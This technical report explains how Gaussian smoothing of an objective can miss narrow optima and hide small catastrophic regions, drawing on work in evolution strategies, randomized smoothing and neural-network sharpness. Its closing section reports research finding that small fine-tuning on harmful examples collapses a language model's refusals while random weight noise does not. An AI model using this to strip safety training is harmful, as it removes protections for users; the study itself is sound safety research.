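# Narrow optima and narrow catastrophes under a smoothed objective

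## Optimising an average over random perturbations

Optimisation is the search for an input that gives a function its best value. The function might return the strength of a bonded beam for each choice of its dimensions, or the score of a game-playing neural network for each setting of its weights. Many methods instead search for the point with the best average value over random displacements, usually Gaussian (bell-curve) ones. This makes the search easier and often makes the answer more robust, but it also changes the problem. The search can miss the best solution if that solution is so narrow that the poor values around it lower its average. It can also settle on a point with a disastrous value if the region of such values is too small to lower the average of a good neighbourhood much.

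The function that an optimiser tries to increase is its objective, f. Its input x can be one number or a list of millions. Larger values of f are better throughout this report, so f is a reward. Much of the literature minimises a loss instead, which is equivalent to maximising its negative. The plot of f over all its inputs is called a landscape. A local optimum is a point that no nearby point beats, and a global optimum is one that no point anywhere beats. A basin is a connected region in which f stays close to its local best value. The term comes from minimisation, where such regions are hollows, but here it covers hilltops too.

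### The smoothed objective

Take a point x and add to each coordinate an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed objective at x is the expected value of f at the displaced point:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σε)]

E is the expected value, ε is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and σ is the smoothing scale. The function f without the subscript is the raw objective. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, use the same definition, which they take from the literature on optimisation without derivatives.

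The same quantity has a second description. The displaced point y = x + σε has a Gaussian density centred on x. Write that density as φ_σ(y − x), and the expectation becomes an integral:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) φ_σ(y − x) dy

This is a weighted average of f, with most of the weight near x. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, φ_σ(y − x) equals φ_σ(x − y), so the integral is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, the operation an image editor uses to blur a photograph. One can compute it by averaging f under a bell-shaped window centred at x, or estimate it by perturbing x at random many times and averaging the rewards. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, illustrate this with the simplest case, an agent that makes one decision by picking a number on a line. If it draws that number from a Gaussian with mean μ, its expected reward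 is the blurred reward function evaluated at μ.

An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the maximum of f_σ is never higher than the maximum of f. As σ shrinks to zero, f_σ(x) approaches f(x) wherever f is continuous and reasonably well behaved.

### Why people smooth

The first attraction is a usable gradient, meaning a direction of steepest increase. In the integral above, x appears only inside the Gaussian density, so differentiating f_σ never requires differentiating f:

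∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σε) ε] / σ

To estimate the smoothed slope, one tries random displacements, weights each by the reward found there, and averages them. In a toy problem from Na and Lee, an action between −1 and 1 earns a reward of 1 if it falls within a small distance of 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The raw slope is zero at almost every action, so it gives an optimiser no direction. The smoothed slope points towards 0.5 from both sides, though it is tiny far from 0.5. Smoothing also removes small bumps on which an optimiser would otherwise get stuck, and a point with a good average tolerates some error in its coordinates.

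Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, illustrate the second attraction with the function x⁴ − 2x² + cos(2πx), which they minimise. Turned upside down, it has four peaks, the two tallest near x = 0.54 and x = −0.54. Once σ passes about 0.58 (their own σ is scaled differently), the average has a single peak, and any uphill climb reaches it. But by symmetry that peak is at x = 0, where the raw objective has a dip. Nachum and colleagues note that smoothing can remove local optima and cannot add any. That is right for a one-dimensional problem like theirs, but it concerns only the number of optima, and the one that remains can be where the raw objective had no peak.

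### Where the averaging comes from

Evolution strategies, a family of search methods loosely modelled on natural selection, are the best-known methods in machine learning that average on purpose. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, apply one to neural networks that control simulated robots or play Atari games. The point being moved is θ, the list of the network's parameters. Each round starts with n random Gaussian vectors ε₁ to εₙ. The algorithm runs the network with parameters θ + σεᵢ for a whole episode, records the total reward Fᵢ, and then moves θ to θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is a step size. That sum is a sampled version of the gradient formula above, so with raw rewards the algorithm climbs what Salimans and colleagues call a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original objective. In practice they replace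 the rewards in each round by their ranks, which removes the influence of outliers. A catastrophic reward of −1,000,000 then has the same effect as any other reward that ranks last in its batch, so the algorithm no longer climbs exactly the plain mean f_σ.

Engineers average for a different reason, which is that manufactured parts never match their specifications exactly. Singh, Pflug and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Design Optimization for Enhancing Delamination Resistance of Composites*, choose the shape of hard inclusions in a layered beam so that its layers resist peeling apart. A slight change in shape can switch the path of the crack and make the computed resistance jump. The design with the highest computed resistance may lie right at the edge of such a jump, so they optimise the expected resistance over Gaussian perturbations of the design, which pushes the solution away from the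 edge. Perturbations can also be uniform. *A Novel Dual-Stage Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Robust Solutions* (2024) describes the usual practice in evolutionary robust optimisation as maximising a "mean effective objective function", which weights all points in a neighbourhood equally.

Averaging can also be unintended. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a motor, a common kind of policy computes a mean action and adds Gaussian noise so that the agent tries alternatives. This averages the reward over nearby actions, which smooths it. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that, for a fixed situation, the expected return as a function of the mean action and the variance obeys the heat equation, with variance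 in place of time. As the noise grows, sharp features of the reward spread out and fade, like a hot spot in a metal bar. The smoothed reward is easier to optimise but less like the original, and with too much noise the optimum can vanish.

Over many steps, the return that follows an action also depends on later actions, which are noisy too, so the function being blurred already contains the effects of noise. Na and Lee warn that a value function with noise at every future step generally differs from the noiseless value function blurred once at the end. This complication disappears when the noise is in the parameters. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two schemes. Action noise is drawn afresh at every step, while parameter noise is drawn once per episode and leaves the policy deterministic until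 the episode ends. With parameter noise, the expected return is exactly f_σ, with the policy's parameters as x.

### A search aid or a model of real noise

What counts as a mistake depends on whether the noise will still be present when someone uses the result, which the formula does not specify.

Practitioners often use noise only during training, then switch it off and deploy the centre of the distribution, x. The value of that deployed point is f(x), regardless of f_σ(x). Montenegro and colleagues describe this as common practice, because noisy controllers tend not to meet the standards of reliability, safety and traceability that vehicles or industrial plants require. They also explain that low noise keeps the training objective close to the one that matters, but learning can slow down badly or stall on a poor local optimum. Adding noise makes learning easier but moves the training objective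 further from the target.

One remedy is to shrink σ during the search. Starnes and colleagues describe the standard method, Gaussian homotopy continuation: find an optimum of the heavily smoothed landscape, start from there on a slightly less smoothed one, and repeat until almost no smoothing remains. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, also suggests decaying the noise, because smoothing can move the global optimum. Continuation relies on a continuous path from the smoothed optimum to a good optimum of the raw objective, and Starnes and colleagues concede that such a path may not exist. Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed because they saw no benefit from adapting it. Montenegro and colleagues also fix it, because learning the noise level along with the policy invalidates the known guarantees on how many samples plain policy gradient methods need.

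For Singh and colleagues, σ represents the scatter in real parts, which remains after the optimisation is over, so they care about f_σ and treat f as an idealisation. They also use smoothing to help the search. Their algorithm starts with a σ larger than the real one, to get past poor local optima, then reduces it to the σ that describes the expected perturbations. A pure search method would keep reducing it towards zero. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) quotes Kruisselbrink's definition of robust optimisation, which contains the same two aims: finding optimal solutions despite noise, and finding solutions that are themselves robust to noise.

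A smoothed search that ignores a tall, very narrow peak is right to do so if the noise is real, because no factory could hold the design on the peak. If the noise was only a search aid, the search has missed the best available solution. The distinction matters equally for a small disastrous region. Under real noise, the system lands in the region with some probability, and the mean accounts for that probability, though whether it does so in the right way is a separate question. When the noise is absent in deployment, the deployed point is either inside the region or outside it, and a good value of f_σ is possible in either case.

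### A landscape with a hill, a pit and a peak

A one-dimensional landscape is enough to show both kinds of loss. It is the sum of three Gaussian bumps, each of the form A·exp(−(x − c)²/2w²), where c is the centre, A the height (negative for a pit) and w the width.

| Feature | Centre c | Height A | Width w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | −10 | 6 | 2 |
| Pit | −10 | −50 | 0.01 |
| Peak | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

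A bump falls to about 61% of its peak height at a distance w from its centre, and to about 1% at 3w. The Gaussian shape is convenient because taking a Gaussian average of the bump gives another Gaussian bump, lower and wider.

The hill is twenty times as wide as the peak and two hundred times as wide as the pit. At x = 0, halfway between the hilltop and the peak, the reward is below 0.0001 and practically flat in both directions. It starts to rise several units before the hilltop, but only very close to the peak. At x = 9.7 it is still only about 0.1, and at x = 10 it reaches its maximum of 10. The pit is even harder to find. It lies exactly at the top of the hill, x = −10, where the reward is 6 − 50 = −44, but 0.05 to either side the pit has almost no effect and the reward is just under 6.

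## How width, height and dimension decide what survives smoothing

The hill, the pit and the peak are all Gaussian bumps, so one calculation shows what smoothing does to each of them.

### The shrinkage formula

A one-dimensional Gaussian bump of height A and width w has the same shape as the probability density of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation w. That density has a maximum of 1/(w√(2π)), so the bump equals the density multiplied by Aw√(2π). Smoothing convolves the bump with the density of the noise, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Convolving two densities gives the density of the sum of two independent variables, and here that sum is Gaussian with variance w² + σ². The convolved density therefore has a maximum of 1/√(2π(w² + σ²)). Multiplying this by Aw√(2π) gives the smoothed bump's height, A·w/√(w² + σ²).

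A round bump in d dimensions is a product of d one-dimensional bumps, one for each coordinate. The noise in each coordinate is independent, so the averages multiply as well, and the shrinkage factor appears d times:

smoothed height = A · (w / √(w² + σ²))^d

The bump keeps its centre, and its width grows to √(w² + σ²) whatever d is.

In the one-dimensional landscape, smoothing with σ = 1 lowers the hill from 6 to 5.37 and the peak from 10 to 1.00, and it shrinks the pit from −50 to −0.50. At x = −10, the raw reward is −44 but the smoothed reward is about 4.87. The pit is five times as deep as the peak is tall, but it has half the effect on the average because it is ten times narrower.

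The derivation holds for either sign of A, so a peak and a pit of equal width lose the same fraction of their size. That fraction does not depend on what else the landscape contains, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. One can therefore smooth each feature separately and add the results.

When w is much smaller than σ, the formula reduces to A·w^d/σ^d. The product A·w^d is proportional to the bump's integral, its height times the volume it occupies. A narrow feature of any shape contributes its integral times the density of the Gaussian window at that spot, as long as the window is nearly flat across the feature. Greater height can offset a smaller width, but the required increase in height rises steeply with dimension. If the width halves, the height must double in one dimension, grow 1,024-fold in ten, and about 10³⁰-fold in a hundred.

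Because only the integral matters, very different features can look nearly identical after smoothing. In one dimension with σ = 1, a peak of height 10 and width 0.1 has a smoothed height of 0.995, and a peak of height 100 and width 0.01 has a smoothed height of 1.000. Both smoothed peaks have a width of about 1.

Smoothing can also merge neighbouring peaks, as it did with the four-peaked function of Starnes and colleagues. Two equal bumps become a single bump, centred halfway between them, when their centres are at most 2√(w² + σ²) apart. *Entropy-SGD* (2016), which proposes a different way of steering neural-network training towards wide valleys, objects that smoothing a loss can create an artificial minimum between two sharp valleys.

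### The effect of dimension

When a bump is exactly as wide as the noise, smoothing leaves a fraction 2^(−d/2) of its height in d dimensions, which is a half in two dimensions, about 3% in ten and about 10⁻¹⁵ in a hundred. Wider bumps keep more of their height, but the fraction they keep also shrinks as the dimension grows.

| Dimensions d | Height left if w = σ | Height left if w = 10σ | Width needed to keep half the height |
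|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 99.5% | 0.58σ |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 1σ |
| 10 | 3.1% | 95% | 2.6σ |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 61% | 8.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 0.7% | 27σ |

The width in the last column grows as roughly 0.85σ√d. For a network with a million parameters, a round bump would have to be about 850 times as wide as σ to keep half its height. A bump much wider than σ can therefore still lose most of its height if its width is small compared with σ√d.

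The choice of solution depends on how much each bump shrinks relative to the others. If all the bumps have the same width and lie far apart, smoothing scales them by the same factor and the tallest stays the tallest. But small differences in width become large differences in height after smoothing. In 1,000 dimensions, a bump of width 30σ keeps 57% of its height, while one of width 10σ keeps 0.7%. The narrower bump must start about 83 times as tall to be the taller one after smoothing.

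These figures assume that the bump is equally narrow in every direction. If its width in direction i is wᵢ, the shrinkage factor is the product of the terms wᵢ/√(wᵢ² + σ²). The term is close to 1 for directions in which the bump is much wider than σ, so only the narrow directions shrink it substantially. The number of narrow directions in a real parameter space is an empirical question.

The table also keeps σ, the noise per coordinate, fixed as d grows. If the overall size of the perturbation is fixed at r instead, so that σ = r/√d, the shrinkage factor approaches exp(−r²/2w²), a limit independent of d. A bump of width r then keeps about 61% of its height in any high dimension. The heights in the table collapse because every coordinate receives a full σ of noise.

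### How far the perturbations reach

The squared length of the perturbation σε is σ² times the sum of d squared standard normal variables, each with mean 1. When d is large, the sum is usually close to d, so the length is close to σ√d. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7σ, however large d is. In 1,000 dimensions, σ√d is about 31.6σ, and nearly every perturbation has a length within 2σ of that.

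Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian rarely land near its centre, even though the density is highest there, because the region near the centre has very little volume. The chance of landing within a distance σ of the centre is 68% in one dimension, 39% in two, and about 1 in 5,800 in ten.

The length of the noise explains the 0.7% in the table. A typical perturbation in 1,000 dimensions has length 31.6σ, which is 3.16 widths for a bump of width 10σ. At that distance from its centre, the bump has exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its peak height. The smoothed value at a point x is in effect an average over a thin shell around x, and the reward at x itself hardly affects it. If someone trains with noise in many dimensions and then switches the noise off, they deploy a point whose immediate surroundings were almost certainly never sampled in training.

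### Regions that shrink and vanish

A theorem about image classifiers gives the same result for features with sharp edges. Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against small malicious changes to its input. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. It also certifies a radius within which no change to the image can alter the returned label. The same mathematics applies even though the averaging here is over inputs. For any one class, let the raw objective be 1 wherever the ordinary classifier assigns that class and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed objective is then the probability that a noisy copy lands in the class's region.

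Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, study how smoothing affects such a region. With c classes, the winning class must have a probability of at least 1/c, so they count a point as still belonging to the class if its smoothed value is at least 1/c. A class usually needs more than that to win, so the real loss can only be greater. They prove that if a region fits inside a ball of radius R, the smallest ball containing it shrinks once σ exceeds R√(c/(2(d − 1))). Once σ exceeds R√(c/d), no point anywhere still belongs to the class.

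These thresholds are sufficient for the region to vanish, but it can vanish at a smaller σ. For two classes and a ball of radius 1, the proven threshold is σ = 0.816 in 3 dimensions and σ = 0.2 in 50. Mohapatra and colleagues compute the probabilities numerically and find that the ball already vanishes at σ = 0.651 and σ = 0.141, respectively. Multiplied by √d, these values are 1.13 and 1.00, so the region disappears when the typical length of the noise, about σ√d, roughly equals the region's radius.

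In high dimensions, the ball disappears abruptly as σ grows. The smoothed value is highest at the ball's centre, where it equals the chance that a perturbation stays within the radius. In 50 dimensions, this chance falls from about 96% at σ = 0.12 to about 13% at σ = 0.16. A Gaussian bump fades more gradually because it has no edge.

Mohapatra and colleagues analyse a cone that extends to infinity. Smoothing makes the cone retreat from its tip by a distance proportional to σ, but the cone never vanishes. A long ridge can therefore survive noise that would erase an isolated peak of the same thickness.

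Regions can also grow with the dimension d. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image lies within √d/2 of the centre of the cube of possible images. Substituting that radius into the vanishing condition for two classes cancels d and gives σ ≈ 0.707. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that, for any class region within the volume spanned by the training images, σ ≥ 0.708 leaves nothing to certify, regardless of d.

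Their experiments measure accuracy separately for each class. The table gives the accuracy for the worst and best classes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One set of classifiers was trained on images with the same noise later used for smoothing, and one other classifier was trained only on clean images.

| σ | Trained on noisy images: worst and best class | Trained on clean images: worst and best class |
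|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8%, 93.4% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.25 | 55.4%, 89.2% | 0%, 72% |
| 0.50 | 42.4%, 81.9% | 0%, 98% |
| 1.00 | 20.8%, 72.8% | not reported |

Before smoothing, the classifier trained on clean images scored between 78% and 96% on every class. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy, while one class scored 98%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.5.

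One would expect this pattern if most class regions were thin compared with the noise and a few were broad enough to contain nearly all the noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the regions' shapes, so the pattern does not show that the thin ones are bounded, as the theorem requires. A simpler account is that a network fails on noisy images if it never saw any in training. The two accounts largely agree, since both imply that the regions around clean images do not extend as far as the noisy images.

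Training on noisy images changes the ordinary classifier, and therefore its regions, before any smoothing. The table shows that this helps a great deal, but the gap between classes still widens as σ grows. Using 25 noisy copies per image instead of one raised the worst class from 67% to 78% at σ = 0.12. With 50 copies it fell back to 68%, and at σ = 0.5 it dropped to zero. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that a region can "shrink", in the sense that its enclosing ball gets smaller, without staying inside the original region, and that in some cases training with noise fully offsets the shrinkage. The imbalance between classes is still a research problem. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training penalty aimed specifically at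 the worst class.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) show that in high dimension the certificates leave almost no room for the obvious remedy of using less noise near thin regions and more elsewhere. If the leading label at a CIFAR-10 image has a probability of 0.999, the certificate cannot cover a neighbouring point whose σ is less than 95.3% of the image's σ. For images of ImageNet size the limit is 99.4%. The limits are this tight because the perturbations lie in thin shells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so perturbations at the original σ have lengths near 55.4σ, while those at 95.3% of it have lengths near 52.8σ. Both shells are only about 0.7σ thick, so they barely overlap, and results from one give very little information about the other.

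### Ripples and the heat equation

One can also describe a landscape as a sum of waves of different lengths, its Fourier series. Smoothing acts on each wave separately. Averaging cos(kx) over Gaussian noise gives

exp(−k²σ²/2) · cos(kx)

so the wave keeps its position and length but loses amplitude. A wave ten times as long as σ keeps 82% of its amplitude. A wave of length 2σ keeps 0.7%, and one of length σ keeps about 3 parts in a billion. Wang and colleagues use this exponential damping to explain how noisy policies smooth a rough reward. (They print the exponent without the factor of one half, but their own heat equation implies it.)

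Smoothing shrinks an isolated bump less than a ripple of similar width. The ups and downs of a ripple cancel, but a bump has only one sign, so averaging spreads out its integral without reducing it. A bump of width w contains waves down to a length of about w. Smoothing removes those much shorter than σ, and the long waves that remain add up to a low, broad bump whose size depends only on the integral.

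The smoothed objective obeys the heat equation, with variance as time, so recovering f from f_σ means running the equation backwards. This is like working out from a lukewarm metal bar where a flame heated it. A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that jumps when the data change slightly. The backward heat equation is a standard example. Undoing the damping means multiplying each wave by exp(k²σ²/2), which is almost 400 million for a wave of length σ. An error of one part in 100 million in f_σ at that wavelength becomes a ripple of height about 4 in the reconstruction. The factor is far larger for shorter waves, reaching about 10³⁴ at length σ/2.

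An optimiser that estimates f_σ from random samples always has some error in its estimate. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a ripple of height 1 and wavelength σ in f_σ takes on the order of 10¹⁷ samples. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) gives exact formulas for smoothed polynomials and close approximations for common deep learning objectives, so sampling is sometimes unnecessary. But anyone who can write down such a formula usually has a formula for f already and doesn't need to reconstruct it.

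Wang and colleagues prove a stronger form of the difficulty. Every smoothed objective has another function arbitrarily close to it, measured by the integral of the squared difference, from which the backward equation cannot start at all. A Gaussian average has no kinks, so a function with even a tiny kink is not the smoothed version of anything. Their proof adds a small multiple of exp(−|x|/2), which has a kink at zero.

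Smoothing never reduces a wave's amplitude exactly to zero, so two different bounded and continuous objectives always have different f_σ. Information is still lost in practice, because the differences become smaller than any realistic measurement error.

No kind of noise can smooth a landscape f and still preserve its narrow features. Wang and colleagues show this with the uncertainty principle, the theorem behind Heisenberg's result in physics. For a function φ whose square integrates to 1, define its spread in space as the integral of |x|²φ(x)², and its spread in frequency as the same integral for its Fourier transform. An average stays close to f only if the noise has little spread in space, and it removes fine detail only if the noise has little spread in frequency. The product of the two spreads is at least d²/(16π²), so they cannot both be small, and the Gaussian already attains this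 bound. Whether the limit harms the result on a particular problem depends on how narrow the best solution is. The simulated quadrotor that Wang and colleagues also tested, for example, has a spike-shaped optimum.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the compromise with a simulated one-legged robot learning to stand. They trained it at four noise levels, using five random seeds for each. Training succeeded at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5 and failed at σ = 0.005 and σ = 5. The failure at the lowest level fits their account of a landscape that remains too jagged to climb. The failure at σ = 5 is harder to interpret because, as they point out, larger noise also makes each gradient estimate more erratic, so the experiment does not isolate the loss of a narrow optimum.

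### Measuring the raw objective again

Wang and colleagues infer from the backward heat equation that policy gradient methods are "inherently ill-posed when reducing the variance". This goes further than their theorem, which is about reconstructing f from f_σ alone. An algorithm that lowers its noise keeps running the policy and collecting rewards, so it gets fresh information about f at every noise level. They show in their appendix that if f and its slopes are bounded, the gradient of f_σ approaches that of f almost everywhere as σ shrinks. When f is extremely jagged, lowering the noise brings the jaggedness back, which makes the search difficult but is a different problem from recovering lost detail.

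Fresh measurements can even lead to the exact global optimum under suitable conditions. Yi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing*, prove this for an algorithm that samples candidates around a point and moves towards the better ones, lowering the noise in stages like the continuation methods described earlier.

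Yi and colleagues prove their result for a logarithmic average that gives more weight to the best outcomes, not for the plain mean f_σ. The algorithm lowers the average's temperature λ together with the noise. Yi and colleagues also assume that the landscape is well behaved around the global optimum and that the density proportional to exp(f/λ), where f is the reward, falls off quickly away from it. The second condition depends on both height and volume, so if a broad hill competes with a narrow optimum, λ has to be low enough for the optimum's extra height to outweigh the hill's extra volume.

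*Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) belongs to a related line of work that transforms f before averaging it, for example by taking its exponential. This also lets a tall peak compensate for a small volume.

New measurements help only in the regions the search visits. Continuation relies on an unbroken path of optima, and *Entropy-SGD* leaves open whether deep networks have one. Other search methods have a similar limitation. *Stochastic global optimization of continuous functions via random walks on Grassmannians* (2026) presents an algorithm that repeatedly searches random low-dimensional slices of the space, and finds that extremely narrow dips in the loss may have little influence on it.

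In the one-dimensional landscape, whether the search detects a narrow feature depends on where it samples. At σ = 1, the highest point of the smoothed objective is x = −10, exactly over the pit. Lowering σ to 0.1 reduces the average there to about 1, while a short step to either side it is still close to 6, so the search can clearly detect the pit and moves away from it. At the same σ, the smoothed peak at x = 10 has a height of about 7 and is the highest point on the line. But it is 20 units away, and a search that samples within a few tenths of a unit of the hilltop does not detect it.

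## In which space is a solution narrow?

The widths in the shrinkage formula are distances in the space where noise is added. For a neural network, that space could be its weights, actions or inputs, and a solution that is broad in one can be very narrow in another. The units also matter. Rescaling a problem so that every coordinate doubles also doubles every width, while σ stays the same.

### One behaviour, two kinds of noise

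A solution can be narrow in parameter space even if it is broad in action space. Suppose a controller has a single parameter θ and always takes the action 100θ. The reward is a Gaussian bump of width 1 centred on the action 5, so the best parameter is 0.05. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the action leaves 99.5% of the reward. Adding the same noise to the parameter shifts the action by about 10 and leaves only 10% of the reward, because the bump's width is 0.01 in units of θ.

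A solution can also be narrow in action space but wide in parameter space. Suppose another controller takes the action 1 if θ is positive and −1 otherwise, and earns a reward only if its action is within 0.01 of 1. At θ = 1, parameter noise with σ = 0.1 practically never changes the sign of θ, so the controller keeps its full reward. Noise of the same size on the action makes it miss the target about 92% of the time.

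The choice between action noise and parameter noise therefore determines which solutions the search penalises for being narrow, although Montenegro and colleagues treat it mainly as a question of learning and deployment. A policy trained with noisy parameters may not tolerate errors in how a machine carries out its actions.

### Rescaling the weights

A solution's width can change even if its behaviour does not. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised this as an objection to the popular idea that networks in flat regions of the loss perform better on new data. They consider networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output. Multiplying all the weights entering a layer of these units by a positive number α and dividing all the weights leaving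 it by α therefore does not change the function the network computes.

The smallest such network has one unit, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. For an input of 1 and a positive a, it outputs ab. Let the reward be −(ab − 1)², so that any pair with ab = 1 is perfect. Now add independent noise with standard deviation σ to both weights. If a is many times larger than σ, the average reward around a perfect pair is

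−σ²(a² + b²) − σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, the pair (1, 1) averages −0.02 and the pair (10, 0.1) averages −1.00. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the noise lowers the second one's average objective 50 times as much.

Dinh and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of these units, any minimum of the loss with nonzero curvature has an equivalent with arbitrarily large curvature. In deeper networks, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. They also consider measuring flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum. Rescaling extends this region without limit, so every minimum has infinite volume and all count as equally flat. A Gaussian average avoids the problem of infinite volume because it gives distant points almost no weight.

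Other ways of parameterising a network allow even more freedom. Weight normalisation represents a vector of weights by its length s and the direction of another vector v, whose own length has no effect on the network. In two dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 turns a v of length 1 by about 0.1 radians, but a v of length 100 by about 0.001 radians. An optimiser can therefore raise the smoothed objective by making v longer, which reduces how far the noise turns it without changing the noiseless network.

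### Noise that scales with the weights

One reply is to make the noise proportional to the weights. *ASAM* (2021) introduced this idea and called it adaptive sharpness. In the version with random noise, each weight wᵢ gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, where ρ is the same for all weights. The output of the two-weight network becomes ab(1 + ρε₁)(1 + ρε₂), which depends on a and b only through their product. With ρ = 0.1, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both average −0.02.

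Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any multiplicative rescaling that preserves the network's function. This measure still depends on the scale of the final outputs. Enlarging the weights of a classifier that already labels every training image correctly can reduce both its loss and its adaptive sharpness, so they also test a version that normalises the outputs. Another limitation is that proportional noise never moves a weight that is exactly zero.

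Another reply is to measure distance by the change in the network's output probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this with the Fisher information matrix and claims that the resulting sharpness is the same in all smooth coordinate systems. Dinh and colleagues had already suggested that such a metric should define flatness, but cautioned that it is degenerate for these networks because some changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged.

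These repairs do not restore the link between sharpness and performance on new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or even negative across 56 vision transformers. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. But the smoothed objective measures only robustness to perturbed weights, which is a separate property from robustness to new data.

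Much of the objection disappears if the noise is fixed in advance. The pair (10, 0.1) performs worse than (1, 1) if both weights have errors of 0.1. In the beam designed by Singh and colleagues, σ describes manufacturing errors, and an engineer who switches from millimetres to inches converts σ along with the dimensions. If the noise is only a search aid, nothing outside the algorithm fixes σ or the coordinates. Which solutions the search overlooks then depends partly on how the programmer happened to write down the network.

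A narrow parameter setting does not imply a narrow behaviour. A smoothed search can move from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) along a ridge of perfect scores without changing the function. Smoothing penalises a behaviour itself only if every parameter setting that produces it is narrow compared with the noise.

### Basins in large language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how far a language model's weights can be moved before its abilities fail. They tested chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. They drew a random Gaussian direction δ, with one standard normal entry per weight, and scored the model at θ + αδ for increasing α. Every weight therefore received noise with standard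 deviation α, whatever the weight's size. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at a perfect 1 up to α = 0.001, and the scores for mathematics and general knowledge held at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. Coding declined slowly and then collapsed:

| Noise per weight α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
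| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The plateau grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had hardly any plateau, and the 32-billion model had the widest, nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The noise isn't scaled to the size of the weights, so part of this trend could come from differences in typical weight size between models. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds a similar trend as networks get wider, using a perturbation as long as the distance between two independently trained networks. That distance hardly grows with width, so each weight moves less in a wider network, which makes the test easier to pass.

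The flat plateau also depends on the scoring method. It appears when each answer counts as either right or wrong. With a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to text, the landscape is smooth and has no such plateau. Chen and colleagues argue that the plateau is more than an effect of rounding small changes away. They gave one harmful request to several noisy copies of the model, always taking the most probable next word, and the copies all refused but worded their replies differently. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one prompt.

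The width of the plateau is less certain than its existence. Chen and colleagues state with 99% confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01, over 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B at its best value, but elsewhere they report a constant score up to a noise level of 0.001. They also give the noise level for their theoretical guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

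They then searched for the worst direction, using gradient steps to find the displacement that did the most damage for its length. In all three models, every ability collapsed at the smallest displacement plotted.

### Effective dimension

The same region can be broad in random directions and very narrow in the worst one because random noise moves the weights very little along any particular direction. With σ = 0.003 and 7 billion weights, a typical perturbation has length σ√d, or about 251, but its component along any one direction chosen beforehand is only about 0.003. By the shrinkage formula, a Gaussian bump that keeps 90% of its height under this noise can be as narrow as 0.006 in one direction if it is very broad in all the others. A step in that direction about 40,000 times shorter than the typical perturbation is enough to leave the bump.

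Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same proportions by applying randomized smoothing to the weights. If a noisy model scores 0.9 on average at σ = 0.003, its average cannot fall below 0.5 until the centre of the noise has moved by about 1.28σ, or 0.004, in any direction. Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further: two runs on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, moved them by 0.25 and 3.14, and a run on harmful examples moved them by 0.071. All three distances are tiny compared with 251, but along the direction of harmful fine-tuning the model's refusals collapsed quickly while its other abilities held. A basin found with random noise therefore gives little protection against training, which does not move the weights in random directions.

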